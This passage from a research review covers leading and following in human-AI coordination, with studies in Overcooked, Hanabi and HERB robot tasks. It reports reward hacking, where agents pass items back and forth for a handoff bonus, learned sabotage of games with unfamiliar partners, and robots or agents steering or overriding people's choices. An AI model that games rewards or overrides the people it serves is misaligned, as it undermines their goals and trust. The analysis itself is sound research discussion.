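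A follower looks for evidence of its partner's plan before it acts. If both partners are followers, neither provides that evidence. In the soup kitchen, two cooks willing to make either soup could stand by the pot until the game ends.

Robots that navigate around each other can get stuck in the same way. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) describes two robots that both stay still because each predicts that the other will move. A robot can try to fix this by planning as if the other were already at its goal. This often gets the robots moving again, but it can fail because both may do it and block each other again.

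Telling everyone to go first doesn't solve the problem either. *DPBench* (2026) tested language models on a version of the dining philosophers problem, in which each diner needs two forks to eat and shares them with the neighbours. If all the diners pick up one fork at once, they deadlock and nobody can eat. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting simultaneously and unable to communicate, deadlocked in 90% of runs. When prompted to vary when they committed, they never deadlocked. They also avoided deadlock when the prompt included an order for picking up the forks, and they ate more than twice as many meals.

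Predicting the partner may not help if the partner reasons in the same way. *Theory of Scene* (2026) found that identical language-model agents in Overcooked chose the same station, so nobody prepared the ingredients it needed. When several targets are equally attractive, an agent that tries to predict its copy's choice remains as uncertain as before. The partners need some difference that decides who goes first.

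### NestRL: learning to go first

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) creates this difference by training agents in levels. Loftin and Oliehoek suggested this approach after proving that no method can work with every adaptive partner. The paper uses a version of Overcooked with three salads, all worth the same and each made from two ingredients. Each cook can reach only one of a salad's two ingredients, so both have to work on the same salad. The cooks have 40 steps to chop the ingredients, put them on a shared plate and deliver it, and they play five games in a row.

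Level 0 consists of three hand-written programs, each of which makes only one salad. A level-1 agent practises with these programs and learns to wait. It committed to a recipe after its partner in 85.5% of games, usually about five steps later. A level-2 agent then practises with ten level-1 agents, which no longer learn. Since these partners tend to wait, the level-2 agent learns to choose a recipe and start on it.

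With new level-1 partners, the level-2 agent committed first in 79.6% of games, compared with 23.3–46.0% for agents trained the standard way, with level-0 partners. Biswas and colleagues define commitment as the moment a cook picks up an ingredient of the recipe the pair eventually puts on the plate. These percentages therefore leave out games in which both cooks waited until the end.

The researchers also trained five existing kinds of agent in both ways. The agents differ mainly in how they represent the partner. LILI, for example, is based on Xie and colleagues' method, while Generalist is a plain network with memory. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pair delivered a salad when the partner was a new level-1 agent.

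| Kind of agent | Practised with rigid partners | Practised with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |

All six did better after practising with adaptive partners, and three of the existing designs then matched or beat NestRL's own. LIAMX went from worst to best. The choice of practice partners therefore seems to matter more than NestRL's particular network. Each kind of agent played with level-1 partners of its own kind, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. The test also favours nested training, because the new partners were trained the same way as the practice partners, with only different random starts.

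Among games in which the pair plated a recipe, the success rate was not significantly higher when the level-2 agent led by committing first (88.7%) than when its partner did (83.1%). This makes sense because the recipes were all equally good, so the pair needed one cook to choose but it didn't matter which.

### Probing what a partner can do

Going first is riskier if the partner may be unable to follow. Biswas and colleagues built a larger kitchen with six salads and 80 steps, in which each level-1 partner could make only two of the salads. The level-2 agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it. The partner responded with an ingredient of its own after a median of 12 steps if it could use the agent's ingredient, and 29 steps if it couldn't. The agent nearly always waited for its partner to handle a suitable ingredient before putting anything on the plate, which it couldn't undo.

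This agent succeeded in 77% of games, compared with 28–41% for the five existing kinds of agent. The existing agents had practised only with rigid partners, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with the same training.

The high success rate came mostly from good first guesses. The agent's first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of games, compared with a third for a random choice, possibly because it remembered what the same partner did in earlier games of the round. When its first choice was wrong, it switched to a suitable ingredient in 61% of games, and only 21% of those games succeeded. When it didn't switch, the pair never succeeded. The agent had learned to probe its partner by choosing an ingredient, but it usually found out what suited the partner too late to use it, so the pair recovered from only about one failed probe in eight.

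Biswas and colleagues had GPT-6.1, a language model with no practice in this kitchen, choose among high-level actions such as chopping or delivering. It succeeded in 89% of games when every partner could make every salad, slightly more than NestRL's 82%, but in only 33% when partners could make just two of the six. With these partners, its success rate rose from 16% in the first game of a round to 46% in the fifth, so the model did learn about its partner, but slowly.

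NestRL's level-2 agent trains only with partners that adapt, while ConventionPlay's final agent also trains with rigid ones. In a second game, where two agents have to collect the same piece of fruit together, NestRL's agent succeeded in 94% of games with rigid partners and 86% of games with adaptive ones. It could evidently yield to a rigid partner without having trained with one, at least when the partner's movements showed which fruit it was heading for.

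### NestRL with people

Biswas and colleagues asked 25 people to play two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, which the researchers chose as the strongest existing method. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Over the five games of a round, the success rate rose with NestRL but stayed about the same with PACE. Participants also felt less rushed with NestRL.

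Participants gave NestRL an average of 4.42 out of 7 for how well it adapted to them, and PACE 2.56. NestRL also averaged higher for proactiveness, 4.24 compared with 2.92, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). People noticed the NestRL agent adapting to them more clearly than they noticed it taking the initiative, even though it had been trained to go first.

The study measured deliveries and ratings but not who chose the recipe, so the agent may have led more, recognised people's choices sooner, or both. Since all the salads were worth the same, the study can't show whether people would let the agent move them to a better plan. It also doesn't separate the effect of nested training from that of the network, because PACE did as well as NestRL in simulation once it had the same practice partners.

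### Rewarding influence directly

ConventionPlay and NestRL reward agents only for success at the task. Influence-Based Team Steering, the method Sheng and Paleja (2026) present in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, adds rewards for influence and steering. They designed it for tasks in which a useful action may bring no reward until several more actions have followed. In their Pipeline layout, for example, cooks have to pass onions along a chain before any reach a pot.

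Their method first trains five teams. In addition to the usual reward, agent i earns

r_inf = average over teammates j of max(q(yⱼ = 1 | o, aᵢ) − ω(yⱼ = 1 | o), 0)

Here o is what the team can see and aᵢ is the agent's action. yⱼ = 1 means that teammate j takes an important action within the next four steps, namely the one that the method predicts will change the positions of cooks and objects most. The network q predicts whether this will happen given the agent's action, while ω makes the same prediction without it.

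Suppose a teammate would have a 20% chance of taking the important action anyway, and a 50% chance after the agent puts an onion within reach. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for influencing that teammate. If the agent's action lowers the chance, the reward is zero. In practice, these rewards are much smaller, so Sheng and Paleja multiply them by five before adding them to the task reward. They also add a small reward for unusual behaviour so that the five teams don't all develop the same habits.

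An action can have a large influence on the kitchen without bringing any soup closer to the counter, and agents can learn to produce whatever the reward counts. Sheng and Paleja tested the shortcut of giving agents a bonus for each handoff. In the three-agent Pipeline layout, these agents averaged 48 points, compared with 105 for agents without a bonus and 156 for agents with the influence reward. Some of them passed the same items back and forth to collect the bonus. The influence reward avoided this failure, but it also measures activity rather than success.

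The next stage therefore links influence to results. A network looks at the last 20 steps of a game and estimates the probability p(m) that the play resembles each of the five teams. Each team has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how well it did at the task. The quality of the current play h is

Q(h) = Σ p(m) S(m)

and the final agent, which practises with members of these teams, earns a steering reward for improving it:

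r_steer = max(Q(hₜ₊₁₀) − Q(hₜ), 0)

For example, suppose two teams have scores of 0.4 and 0.9. If the play has an 80% chance of resembling the weaker team's, its quality is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. If that chance falls to 50% ten steps later, the quality rises to 0.65, and the agent receives a reward of 0.15 for the increase. Sheng and Paleja halve this reward and add it to the task reward.

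The agent could in principle also exploit the steering reward by repeatedly letting the play get worse and then improving it again, since it loses nothing when quality falls. Sheng and Paleja keep the reward small so that it doesn't outweigh the task.

In simulation, the method helped most in Pipeline, where it beat MEP (the population method with an entropy bonus) by about 17% with either two or three agents. It had no advantage over self-play in the two-agent version of Asymmetric Advantages, where an onion supply is close to the pot and agents find rewards easily.

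### One agent with two people

Sheng and Paleja also tested their agent with 30 people. Ten played one-on-one with an AI partner, and the other 20 played in pairs, with one AI partner per pair. Everyone played three layouts with the new agent, with MEP, and with GAMMA, which trains with a wider range of generated partners. Players couldn't talk, and the game advanced only when everyone had chosen a move.

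| Team and layout | MEP | GAMMA | Influence-Based Team Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and one agent, Pipeline | 217.0 | 173.7 | 251.4 |
| Two people and one agent, Forced Coordination | 435.1 | 423.0 | 479.1 |

Sheng and Paleja report significant improvements over the other agents in only these two of the six combinations of layout and team size. With only ten people or ten pairs in each condition, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. People in the three-player teams trusted the AI partners less than they trusted each other.

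A higher score doesn't show that the agent steered anyone, because it may have learned better habits from the stronger teams and been a more useful cook. To test steering, a study would need to check whether people changed their plan after the agent acted, and whether they would have changed it anyway.

A third player also adds a risk that doesn't exist in a pair. Two people may already have a plan that works for them, and an agent that leads one of them away from it can disrupt their cooperation. Sheng and Paleja warn that such an agent could put the task score ahead of what the people want.

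### Who knows which convention is better?

These methods need the designer to supply some of the knowledge that makes leading useful. In ConventionPlay, the designer sets how many conventions the clustering program looks for, which was eight, six and five in the three games. Sriraman and colleagues tested how much this number matters in a version of the matrix game with four conventions, some much harder to discover than others. They used the groups the program found so that the agent practised equally often with each convention. This raised the agent's score by up to 40% when the number of groups was right, and by less when it was wrong, especially when it was too low.

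A missing convention is a more serious problem than a wrong number, because the clustering program can only group agents that already exist. In Yu and colleagues' Distant Tomato kitchen, every practice partner from Fictitious Co-Play made onion soup, so a cross-play matrix of them would contain no tomato convention. In NestRL, the designer writes a program for each recipe, so the agent gets no practice with a recipe the designer forgot. Influence-Based Team Steering doesn't need a list of conventions, but it can only steer towards the kinds of play its five teams have discovered. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that these may not include the cooperation people would prefer.

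The designer also decides which conventions are better, usually through the task score. NestRL's salads are all equally good, so its agent never has to judge which is better. The other two methods rely on the training scores still holding when the agent works with a person.

Suppose the agent learned that a full game of onion soup is worth 300 points and tomato soup 200, but the person's kitchen has a different floor plan and the values there are reversed. The person is making tomato soup, and the agent spends the first tenth of the game trying to get them to switch. If the person is rigid and keeps making tomato soup, the agent yields and they earn 270 points, 30 fewer than if the agent had followed from the start. If the person adapts and switches to onion soup, they earn 180, which is 120 fewer, so the agent's mistake does more harm when the person cooperates.

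If the agent had been right about the recipes, leading the adaptive person would have raised their score from 200 to 270. With probability c of being right, leading is worthwhile when

70c > 120(1 − c), which simplifies to c > 0.63.

Even if the agent is certain the person will switch, it should lead only if it is fairly confident that its plan is better. An agent trained with ConventionPlay gets no practice at this judgement, because the ranking of conventions in each game stays the same throughout training. A designer could vary the ranking between practice games and give the agent some way to find out which ranking applies.

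That would still leave out what the partner wants. ConventionPlay's adaptive partners share the agent's reward, so they always benefit from switching to a higher-scoring convention. The person who likes making tomato soup may be just as able to switch, and an agent that probes only for ability couldn't tell the difference. Yu and colleagues' practice partners with private rewards could represent such people, but if the agent's reward still counted only soups, it would learn which of them it could get to switch and then do so. It would have a reason to hold back only if its own reward included what its partner lost by switching.

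## Experiments with people in Overcooked and Hanabi

Unlike simulated partners, people can tell researchers what they thought of an agent and which one they would rather play with again, so these experiments can measure players' preferences as well as the team's score. Players usually prefer the higher-scoring agent. The exceptions give some clues about when people want a partner to follow them.

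### A learned partner that people disliked

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play two-player Hanabi with each of two agents. One had learned with Other-Play, the method that shuffles the colours during training so that arbitrary codes fail. The other, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules. Each person played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular, because its designers had built it for unfamiliar partners.

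Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). But people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

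One participant gave the Other-Play agent several hints, watched it discard the hinted cards, and stopped seeing any point in the game. A player who gives a hint usually has a plan for the card. If the agent discards that card, the plan fails, and the player sees no better plan in its place. Some people reported a low mental workload with Other-Play, but often because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

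The 19 people who rated their own experience highest gave Other-Play much lower ratings than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes impossible. For example, some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to mean that the partner should discard their fifth card. A person could learn this only by watching the agent for a long time.

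### A larger study changed part of the picture

In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) followed up with a study of 241 people and eight agents. Each person played one practice game and three real games with each of two agents. Three of the eight agents were trained with Off-Belief Learning, which starts from a literal reading of hints. These three received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so people don't object to partners simply because their play is learned.

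In the 2025 study, players gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar ratings. The researchers describe this as largely in line with their 2021 study, but players in that study clearly favoured SmartBot. The difference may come from the players' experience. Most of the 2021 players considered themselves experienced, and the novices among them rated the two agents about equally. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 players rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher on a scale that started at 1.

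In the larger study, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was 0.35 and fell to 0.20 without RandomBot, an agent that picks legal moves at random. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings with RandomBot and 4% without it. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to value points.

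Cross-play scores were no better at predicting how well agents would do with people. Among the agents people played with, Other-Play and an agent called Any-Play scored highest when paired with bots from unrelated projects, averaging more than 16 points. With people, they scored lower than the Off-Belief agents and received markedly lower ratings. When RandomBot was excluded, cross-play scores with unrelated bots had no significant relationship with people's ratings.

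Obvious mistakes seemed to affect ratings more than their number would suggest. Apart from RandomBot, every agent spent at most about 0.5% of its turns discarding cards it should have known were playable. Yet each extra tenth of a percentage point went with a rating about 0.9 points lower on a 35-point scale. This comparison covers seven agents that also differ in many other ways, so it can't show that the mistakes caused the lower ratings.

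More direct evidence comes from a button that let players mark a partner's last move as questionable. Of the clicks after an agent played a card, 43% were about a card the agent should have known was unplayable. Of the clicks after a discard, only 13% were about a card it should have known was playable. So people questioned many moves that were not plain mistakes, perhaps because they couldn't see the reason for them.

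This is a problem for an agent that tries to lead, because its first step towards a better plan often loses the pair points. A person may mistake that step for a blunder and trust the agent less. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational, or explaining such moves to the person beforehand. Avoiding them would rule out some of the moves an agent needs for leading. Explaining them requires a way to communicate, which neither Hanabi nor the usual Overcooked kitchen provides.

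### In Overcooked, the better cook is usually the favourite

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a training method called CoMeDi with 25 people. The method builds up a set of conventions one at a time. Each new convention πₙ should score well with itself but badly with the conventions already in the set, so training maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π\*) + β J_M(πₙ, π\*)

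Here π\* is the earlier convention that works best with the new one, and α and β are weights. Without the third term, agents learn to sabotage games with unfamiliar partners, because the second term rewards low scores in those games. For example, a cook might open the game by putting a plate in an odd place, which only a copy of the cook would pick up. If its partner leaves the plate there, the cook stops working. The third term counts games that begin with a mixture of the two conventions and continue as ordinary self-play. Since an odd opening may now come before a game with a copy, sabotage no longer increases the agent's reward.

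The final CoMeDi agent learns from the whole set. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, it averaged 3.68 points with people, compared with 2.48 for the same method without the third term, 2.24 for a method that rewards different-looking actions, and 2.08 for self-play. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25. CoMeDi received the best ratings on every survey question. Users complained that the two weakest agents blocked their way or stood beside the onions doing nothing.

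One user wrote that CoMeDi adapted to their moves as if it could see into the future. But Sarkar and colleagues leave building an agent that uses the history of play to adapt to its partner for future work. A person can evidently feel that an agent is adapting to them when it only has a good response to each situation.

In the recordings, 20 of the 25 players were closest to the first of the eight conventions in the set, three to the eighth and two to the third. None of them kept to a single convention, so they were less consistent than most simulated partners.

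### Partners that track the player

A person who mixes conventions may also change strategy partway through a game. TALENTS, an agent introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), keeps checking which strategy its partner is using. During training, a neural network sorts recordings of simulated players into K groups with similar strategies, and the agent learns a response to each. During play, the agent gives each group c a weight w_c and updates it after every action a by the partner:

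w̃_c ∝ w_c × p_c(a)^η, and then w_c = (1 − α) w̃_c + α/K

Here p_c(a) is the probability that a member of group c would have taken that action, and η sets how fast the agent learns. The agent then plays the response to the group with the largest weight.

The second step takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among the groups. Suppose there are two groups, η is 1, and each action the partner takes is three times as likely under the right group as under the wrong one. Without sharing, an agent that has observed one strategy for 100 steps must observe the other for 101 steps before it gives the second group more weight. If it shares 5% of the weight at each step, it needs only three steps. In simulation, the version without sharing failed to adjust when the researchers replaced its partner halfway through a game.

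The human study used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, time limits on orders and a bonus for fast deliveries. Each of 119 people played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens. Their partners were TALENTS, GAMMA (which also trains with generated partners) and an agent trained as a best response to a population. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either other partner. People also found working with TALENTS more fluent and trusted it more, but these differences were significant only against the best-response agent, not against GAMMA.

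Tracking a partner may be more useful when the same two players meet repeatedly. In a study of another adaptive agent, *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each partner. CooT coordinated better as it saw more of a player's games, and people often noticed. Half of the participants chose CooT as their favourite.

### Adjusting to a less skilled player

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared six agents in an experiment with 73 people. Their own agent, CECP, practises with a population of partners in thousands of randomly generated kitchens. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next step, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

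Each person played one 200-step game with each agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than all five other agents, including CoMeDi, even though four of them had trained in the test kitchens and CECP had not. People also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way.

CECP takes more initiative when its partner is less skilled. In one situation, the agent holds an onion next to a pot that contains one onion, while another pot contains two. With a well-trained simulated partner, it usually drops the onion into the nearer pot and relies on the partner to help fill both. With a half-trained partner, it more often takes the onion to the other pot and completes that soup itself. When it played with people, the agent's internal estimate of their skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. Zhang and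 colleagues didn't test whether people liked the agent because of this adjustment.

In all these Overcooked studies, the agent with the highest score was also well liked, and the same was true of NestRL. This is partly because the weaker agents in the comparison did badly on both measures. For example, a cook that stands in a doorway delivers fewer soups and annoys the person trying to get past. To find out what people value apart from the score, researchers need a partner that is good at the game but unpleasant to play with.

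### A strong partner that takes what you were going for

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, built such a partner for a different game. A person and an agent move around a circular field and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points each. A player clicks on a target to head for it, and whoever gets there first takes the points. Both players' points count towards the team score. The field holds at most five targets at a time in one version and at most 15 in the other.

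The researchers wrote five agents that plan in nearly the same way but differ in how much they take the person into account. Each of 287 people played both versions with two of the agents and chose a favourite in each version. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose each agent.

| Agent | How it treats the person | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
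| Ignorant | Ignores what the person is heading for | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the person's current targets alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Also pauses to match the person's pace | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Also goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, teams scored most with the Ignorant agent and almost as much with Omit, yet people chose the Ignorant agent in only one comparison in five. With many targets, teams scored slightly more with Omit than with the Ignorant agent, but the difference was not significant. Omit left alone the targets the person had already chosen and made its own decisions about everything else. An agent could therefore become far more popular this way with little or no loss in team score.

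More deference than that didn't always help. When there were only a few targets, people liked Bottom-Feeder because it left them the valuable ones. With 15 targets, there were enough valuable ones for both players, so a partner wasted time by collecting the worst ones. Bottom-Feeder's popularity fell from 67% to 44%, and people also rated it the least competent of the five.

Mayer and colleagues then looked at what predicted people's choices. When there were few targets, people avoided agents that often took targets the person was heading for. In both versions, people preferred agents whose individual score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Once the analysis included these factors, neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect. The screen showed both players' scores beside the team's, which may have made people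 care more about the gap.

Together, these measurements correctly predicted which agent people preferred in only 62% of comparisons. Questionnaire answers, such as whether the agent felt like a teammate, predicted it in more than 80%. People gave those answers just before they chose, which makes the higher figure less impressive, but the gap still suggests that scores and collisions miss much of what people respond to.

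The agents knew exactly which target the person wanted because the person clicked on it. An agent in Overcooked lacks this advantage and has to guess. A cook walking towards the onions might be going for the dishes behind them, so an agent that tries to keep out of the way can still misjudge where the cook is going.

People also seem to want a partner that keeps to its own plan for a while. The agents switched to a new plan only if its expected score was at least 20% higher. In trial runs, players found the agents erratic when this threshold was lower and rigid when it was higher.

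### Seeing and setting what the partner does

Predictability and control are easy to confuse, because someone who tells a partner what to do also knows what to expect. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, separated the two using an Overcooked agent whose behavior people can adjust. Like Yu and colleagues' tomato cooks, the agent trains with extra rewards of random size for particular actions, but it also observes the size of each reward, so it learns a different way of playing for each setting. After training, a person can change these settings, for instance to encourage the agent to deliver soups and discourage it from putting onions in pots.

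In a first experiment, 59 people compared this agent with one trained by self-play, without seeing any settings. In four of the five kitchens, the adjustable agent scored higher and most people preferred it. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, it didn't score higher and most people didn't prefer it.

The second experiment had 116 participants. In some rounds they chose the agent's settings, in others they saw settings they couldn't change, and in the rest the settings were hidden. After each round, they rated the agent on 21-point scales. The first two rows of the table compare ratings with those from the hidden-settings rounds, after accounting for the number of soups the team delivered. The last row gives the effect of one more soup on the ratings.

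| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Person chooses the settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Team delivers one more soup | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

People found the agent more predictable when they could see its settings, whether or not they had chosen them. Choosing the settings also made the agent seem significantly more effective and enjoyable, by slightly more than an extra soup would have, but only seeing them did not. So in this game, people valued control for more than the predictability it brought. When they could pick a partner for the final round in each kitchen, most picked the one they could control.

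People also expected more of the agent when they could control it. Ratings dropped when the agent seemed to ignore its settings, and they dropped further when the person had chosen those settings. An agent that accepts instructions and then doesn't follow them may therefore lose more goodwill than one that never took instructions.

In three of the five kitchens, people mostly encouraged one job and discouraged the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people give up some points for predictability. Alternatively, people may have wanted one of the jobs for themselves, or may not have known after three rounds which settings scored best. In Forced Coordination, where only the agent could do both jobs, nearly everyone encouraged both.

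### Nobody assigned the lead

None of these experiments had the person lead in one condition and the agent in another. McDonald and Gonzalez came closest, because a person who sets the agent's habits decides in advance how to divide the work. But when people couldn't change the settings, the settings were chosen at random. The agent never tried to move anyone to a different plan. The agents in NestRL and Influence-Based Team Steering were trained to lead, but neither study recorded whether people changed plans as a result.

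Most of the kitchens also had only one recipe. The players could disagree about routes and jobs, but in those kitchens an agent could not lead them to a more valuable soup. So we can't infer from the finding that people dislike losing a target they have chosen how they would react to an agent that was visibly right about a better recipe. They might resent the interruption and still be glad of it by the end of the game.

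It is also unclear whether people prefer to be led when they are busy. The 2021 Hanabi study and the TALENTS study asked people about their mental workload, but neither varied it. Someone who is also trying to remember a list of orders might welcome an agent that chooses the recipe. But they might be less likely to notice the onion on the counter, and then the agent's attempt to lead would fail even if they were willing to follow. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving half the players a second task and recording what all the players looked at as well as what they cooked.

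### Short games with paid strangers

Most participants spent only a few minutes with each agent. Rounds lasted 45 seconds in McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment, three minutes in the target game and four in the TALENTS study. Such short sessions favour agents that people understand immediately. A player who stayed with Other-Play for a hundred games might learn its codes and come to like it, just as human Hanabi partners get better together. Scores in the 2021 study were already rising between the first three games and the last three. Over a month, people could also tire of a partner that always gives way, even if they liked it at first.

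Several studies also paid a bonus for points or soups, which gave every player a reason to share the agent's goal and set aside their own preferences. This makes scores easier to compare, but it leaves out people who want something else, such as to make tomato soup. An agent that overrides such people could still do well in these studies.

The stakes were also low. A bad decision lost the team a soup or a few cards, and nobody was held responsible for it. We can't tell from these games whether people would want more control over an agent that handles medicines or money, or would be more willing to defer to one that knows more than they do.

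Participants also had little reason to quit, because they were paid for finishing and had to put up with an agent they disliked for only a few minutes. The team lead in Çelikok and colleagues' example could stop using her assistant, an outcome that scores from completed games don't measure.

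## Robot experiments on who chooses the plan

Between 2014 and 2017, two groups of roboticists ran a kind of experiment that the Overcooked studies did not include. One group gave a person and a robot different plans for the same job and recorded who gave way. The other varied who assigned the work in a small assembly team.

In the first group's main task, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces the door or faces away from it. HERB's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the door only when HERB faces it, so the researchers treat that plan as better. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

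### A model of how people switch plans

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced the bounded-memory adaptation model for this task in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016). In the model, the person and the robot may follow different plans at each step. The person looks back over the last k steps, assumes the robot's plan is the one it followed most often, and switches to it with probability α, their adaptability. Otherwise, the person keeps their own plan.

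The robot doesn't know α, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each value α might have. The researchers used five values, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot starts with all five equally likely and the two have just pushed in opposite directions. If the person pushes their own way again, the robot multiplies each probability by 1 − α, the chance of that response, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

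b′(α) = b(α)(1 − α) / Σ b(a)(1 − a)

The sum runs over all five values. If the person switches, the robot multiplies by α instead. (The full model also allows for occasional random moves.)

| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Chance of switching next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Person refuses once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
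| Person refuses twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Person switches at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A planning program then finds the moves with the highest expected reward, allowing for what each move would reveal about α. In one version of the task, the better plan is worth 20 points, the other is worth 15, and each step of delay cuts the reward by 10%. If both plans take equally long, leading earns more than following when the person switches to the robot's plan after two lost steps (20 × 0.9² = 16.2), but less when the switch takes three (14.6). The break-even rule for leading describes the same trade-off. In the experiments, HERB always began by turning the table its own way, and it yielded once it estimated that the person was very unlikely to adapt.

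The model's predictions depend on k. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set k to 1, and in 23% of cases the person and HERB kept swapping plans. HERB would yield just as the person switched to its plan. When the person then went back to their original plan, this matched HERB's latest move, so HERB wrongly classed them as adaptable and went back to insisting on its own plan. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. With k = 3, HERB recognised that such a person was returning to their own plan.

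### Carrying the table

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the main experiment more fully. The 69 participants took part online, clicking buttons and watching videos of HERB turning the table. The researchers told them that the table was already rotated slightly towards the worse position, and excluded anyone who still preferred HERB's plan.

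Each participant worked with one of three versions of HERB. The first never adapted, and everyone who worked with it ended up using HERB's plan because they couldn't finish otherwise. The second swapped roles with the person for a round to learn their preference, a method called cross-training, and 26% of people adopted HERB's plan. The third estimated α, and 57% of people adopted HERB's plan.

People trusted the version that estimated α more than the one that never adapted (p = 0.048), but were not significantly more satisfied with it. Trust in it was no more than half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than trust in the cross-trained version. Several people who adapted made excuses for HERB, such as that it couldn't move backwards. Some who wanted to keep their own plan described the version that never adapted as stubborn.

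Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa expected that yielding would help later, because people who got their way would trust HERB more and become more willing to adapt. An experiment in which 43 people repeated the task did not support this. In another, with 58 people, those who hadn't adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they met HERB in a corridor and had to choose a side to pass on. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." When a robot yields, some people may therefore learn not to adapt to it.

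### Sharing control of an arm

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test with 51 people and a physical robot. It used the task in which a person steers an assistive arm by joystick towards one of two bottles. Each person chose a bottle, and the researchers then set the robot's rewards so that the other bottle was better.

Here the person can't block the robot's plan by pushing the other way, because only the robot moves the arm. A robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore gave it 11 points for its own bottle and 10 for the person's, and deducted 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement. The extra point outweighs the deductions for at most three such steps, ignoring any discount for delay. The arm's opening move straight ahead is a probe with only half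 that deduction per step, because the person can't tell which bottle it is heading for.

The penalty discourages the robot from overriding people but doesn't prevent it. In simulation, the robot sometimes found out that a person was stubborn only when the arm was already close to its own bottle, and it then continued to that bottle.

| Robot | Table: people who ended with the robot's plan | Bottles: people who switched in at least one of three trials |
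|---|---|---|
| Always adapts to the person | 26% | 2 of 17 |
| Estimates adaptability | 57% | 12 of 16 |
| Never adapts | 100% (no other way to finish) | The arm ignored their choice |

Teams scored significantly more with the robot that estimated α than with the one that always adapted. As Nikolaidis and colleagues point out, the robot that never adapted scored highest by definition, because it always went to the bottle worth 11. But people trusted it significantly less than the robot that estimated α, whose average trust rating was 3.94 out of 5. Trust did not differ significantly between the robot that estimated α and the one that always adapted, though a comparison of groups of 16 and 17 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

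The comparison with the robot that never adapted has another weakness. The researchers warned people in the other two groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs. They report no such warning for the people whose robot never adapted, so some of that group's loss of trust may have come from surprise.

### What HERB says

The person can't see HERB's reason for its plan, so telling them seems an obvious remedy. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added speech to the online table task. Its model includes a second unknown, compliance, the probability that a person follows a spoken command. HERB can push first, give a command if the person refuses, and yield if they ignore the command. The main experiment had 151 participants, and a follow-up added the third line in the table.

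| What HERB could say | People who adopted its plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

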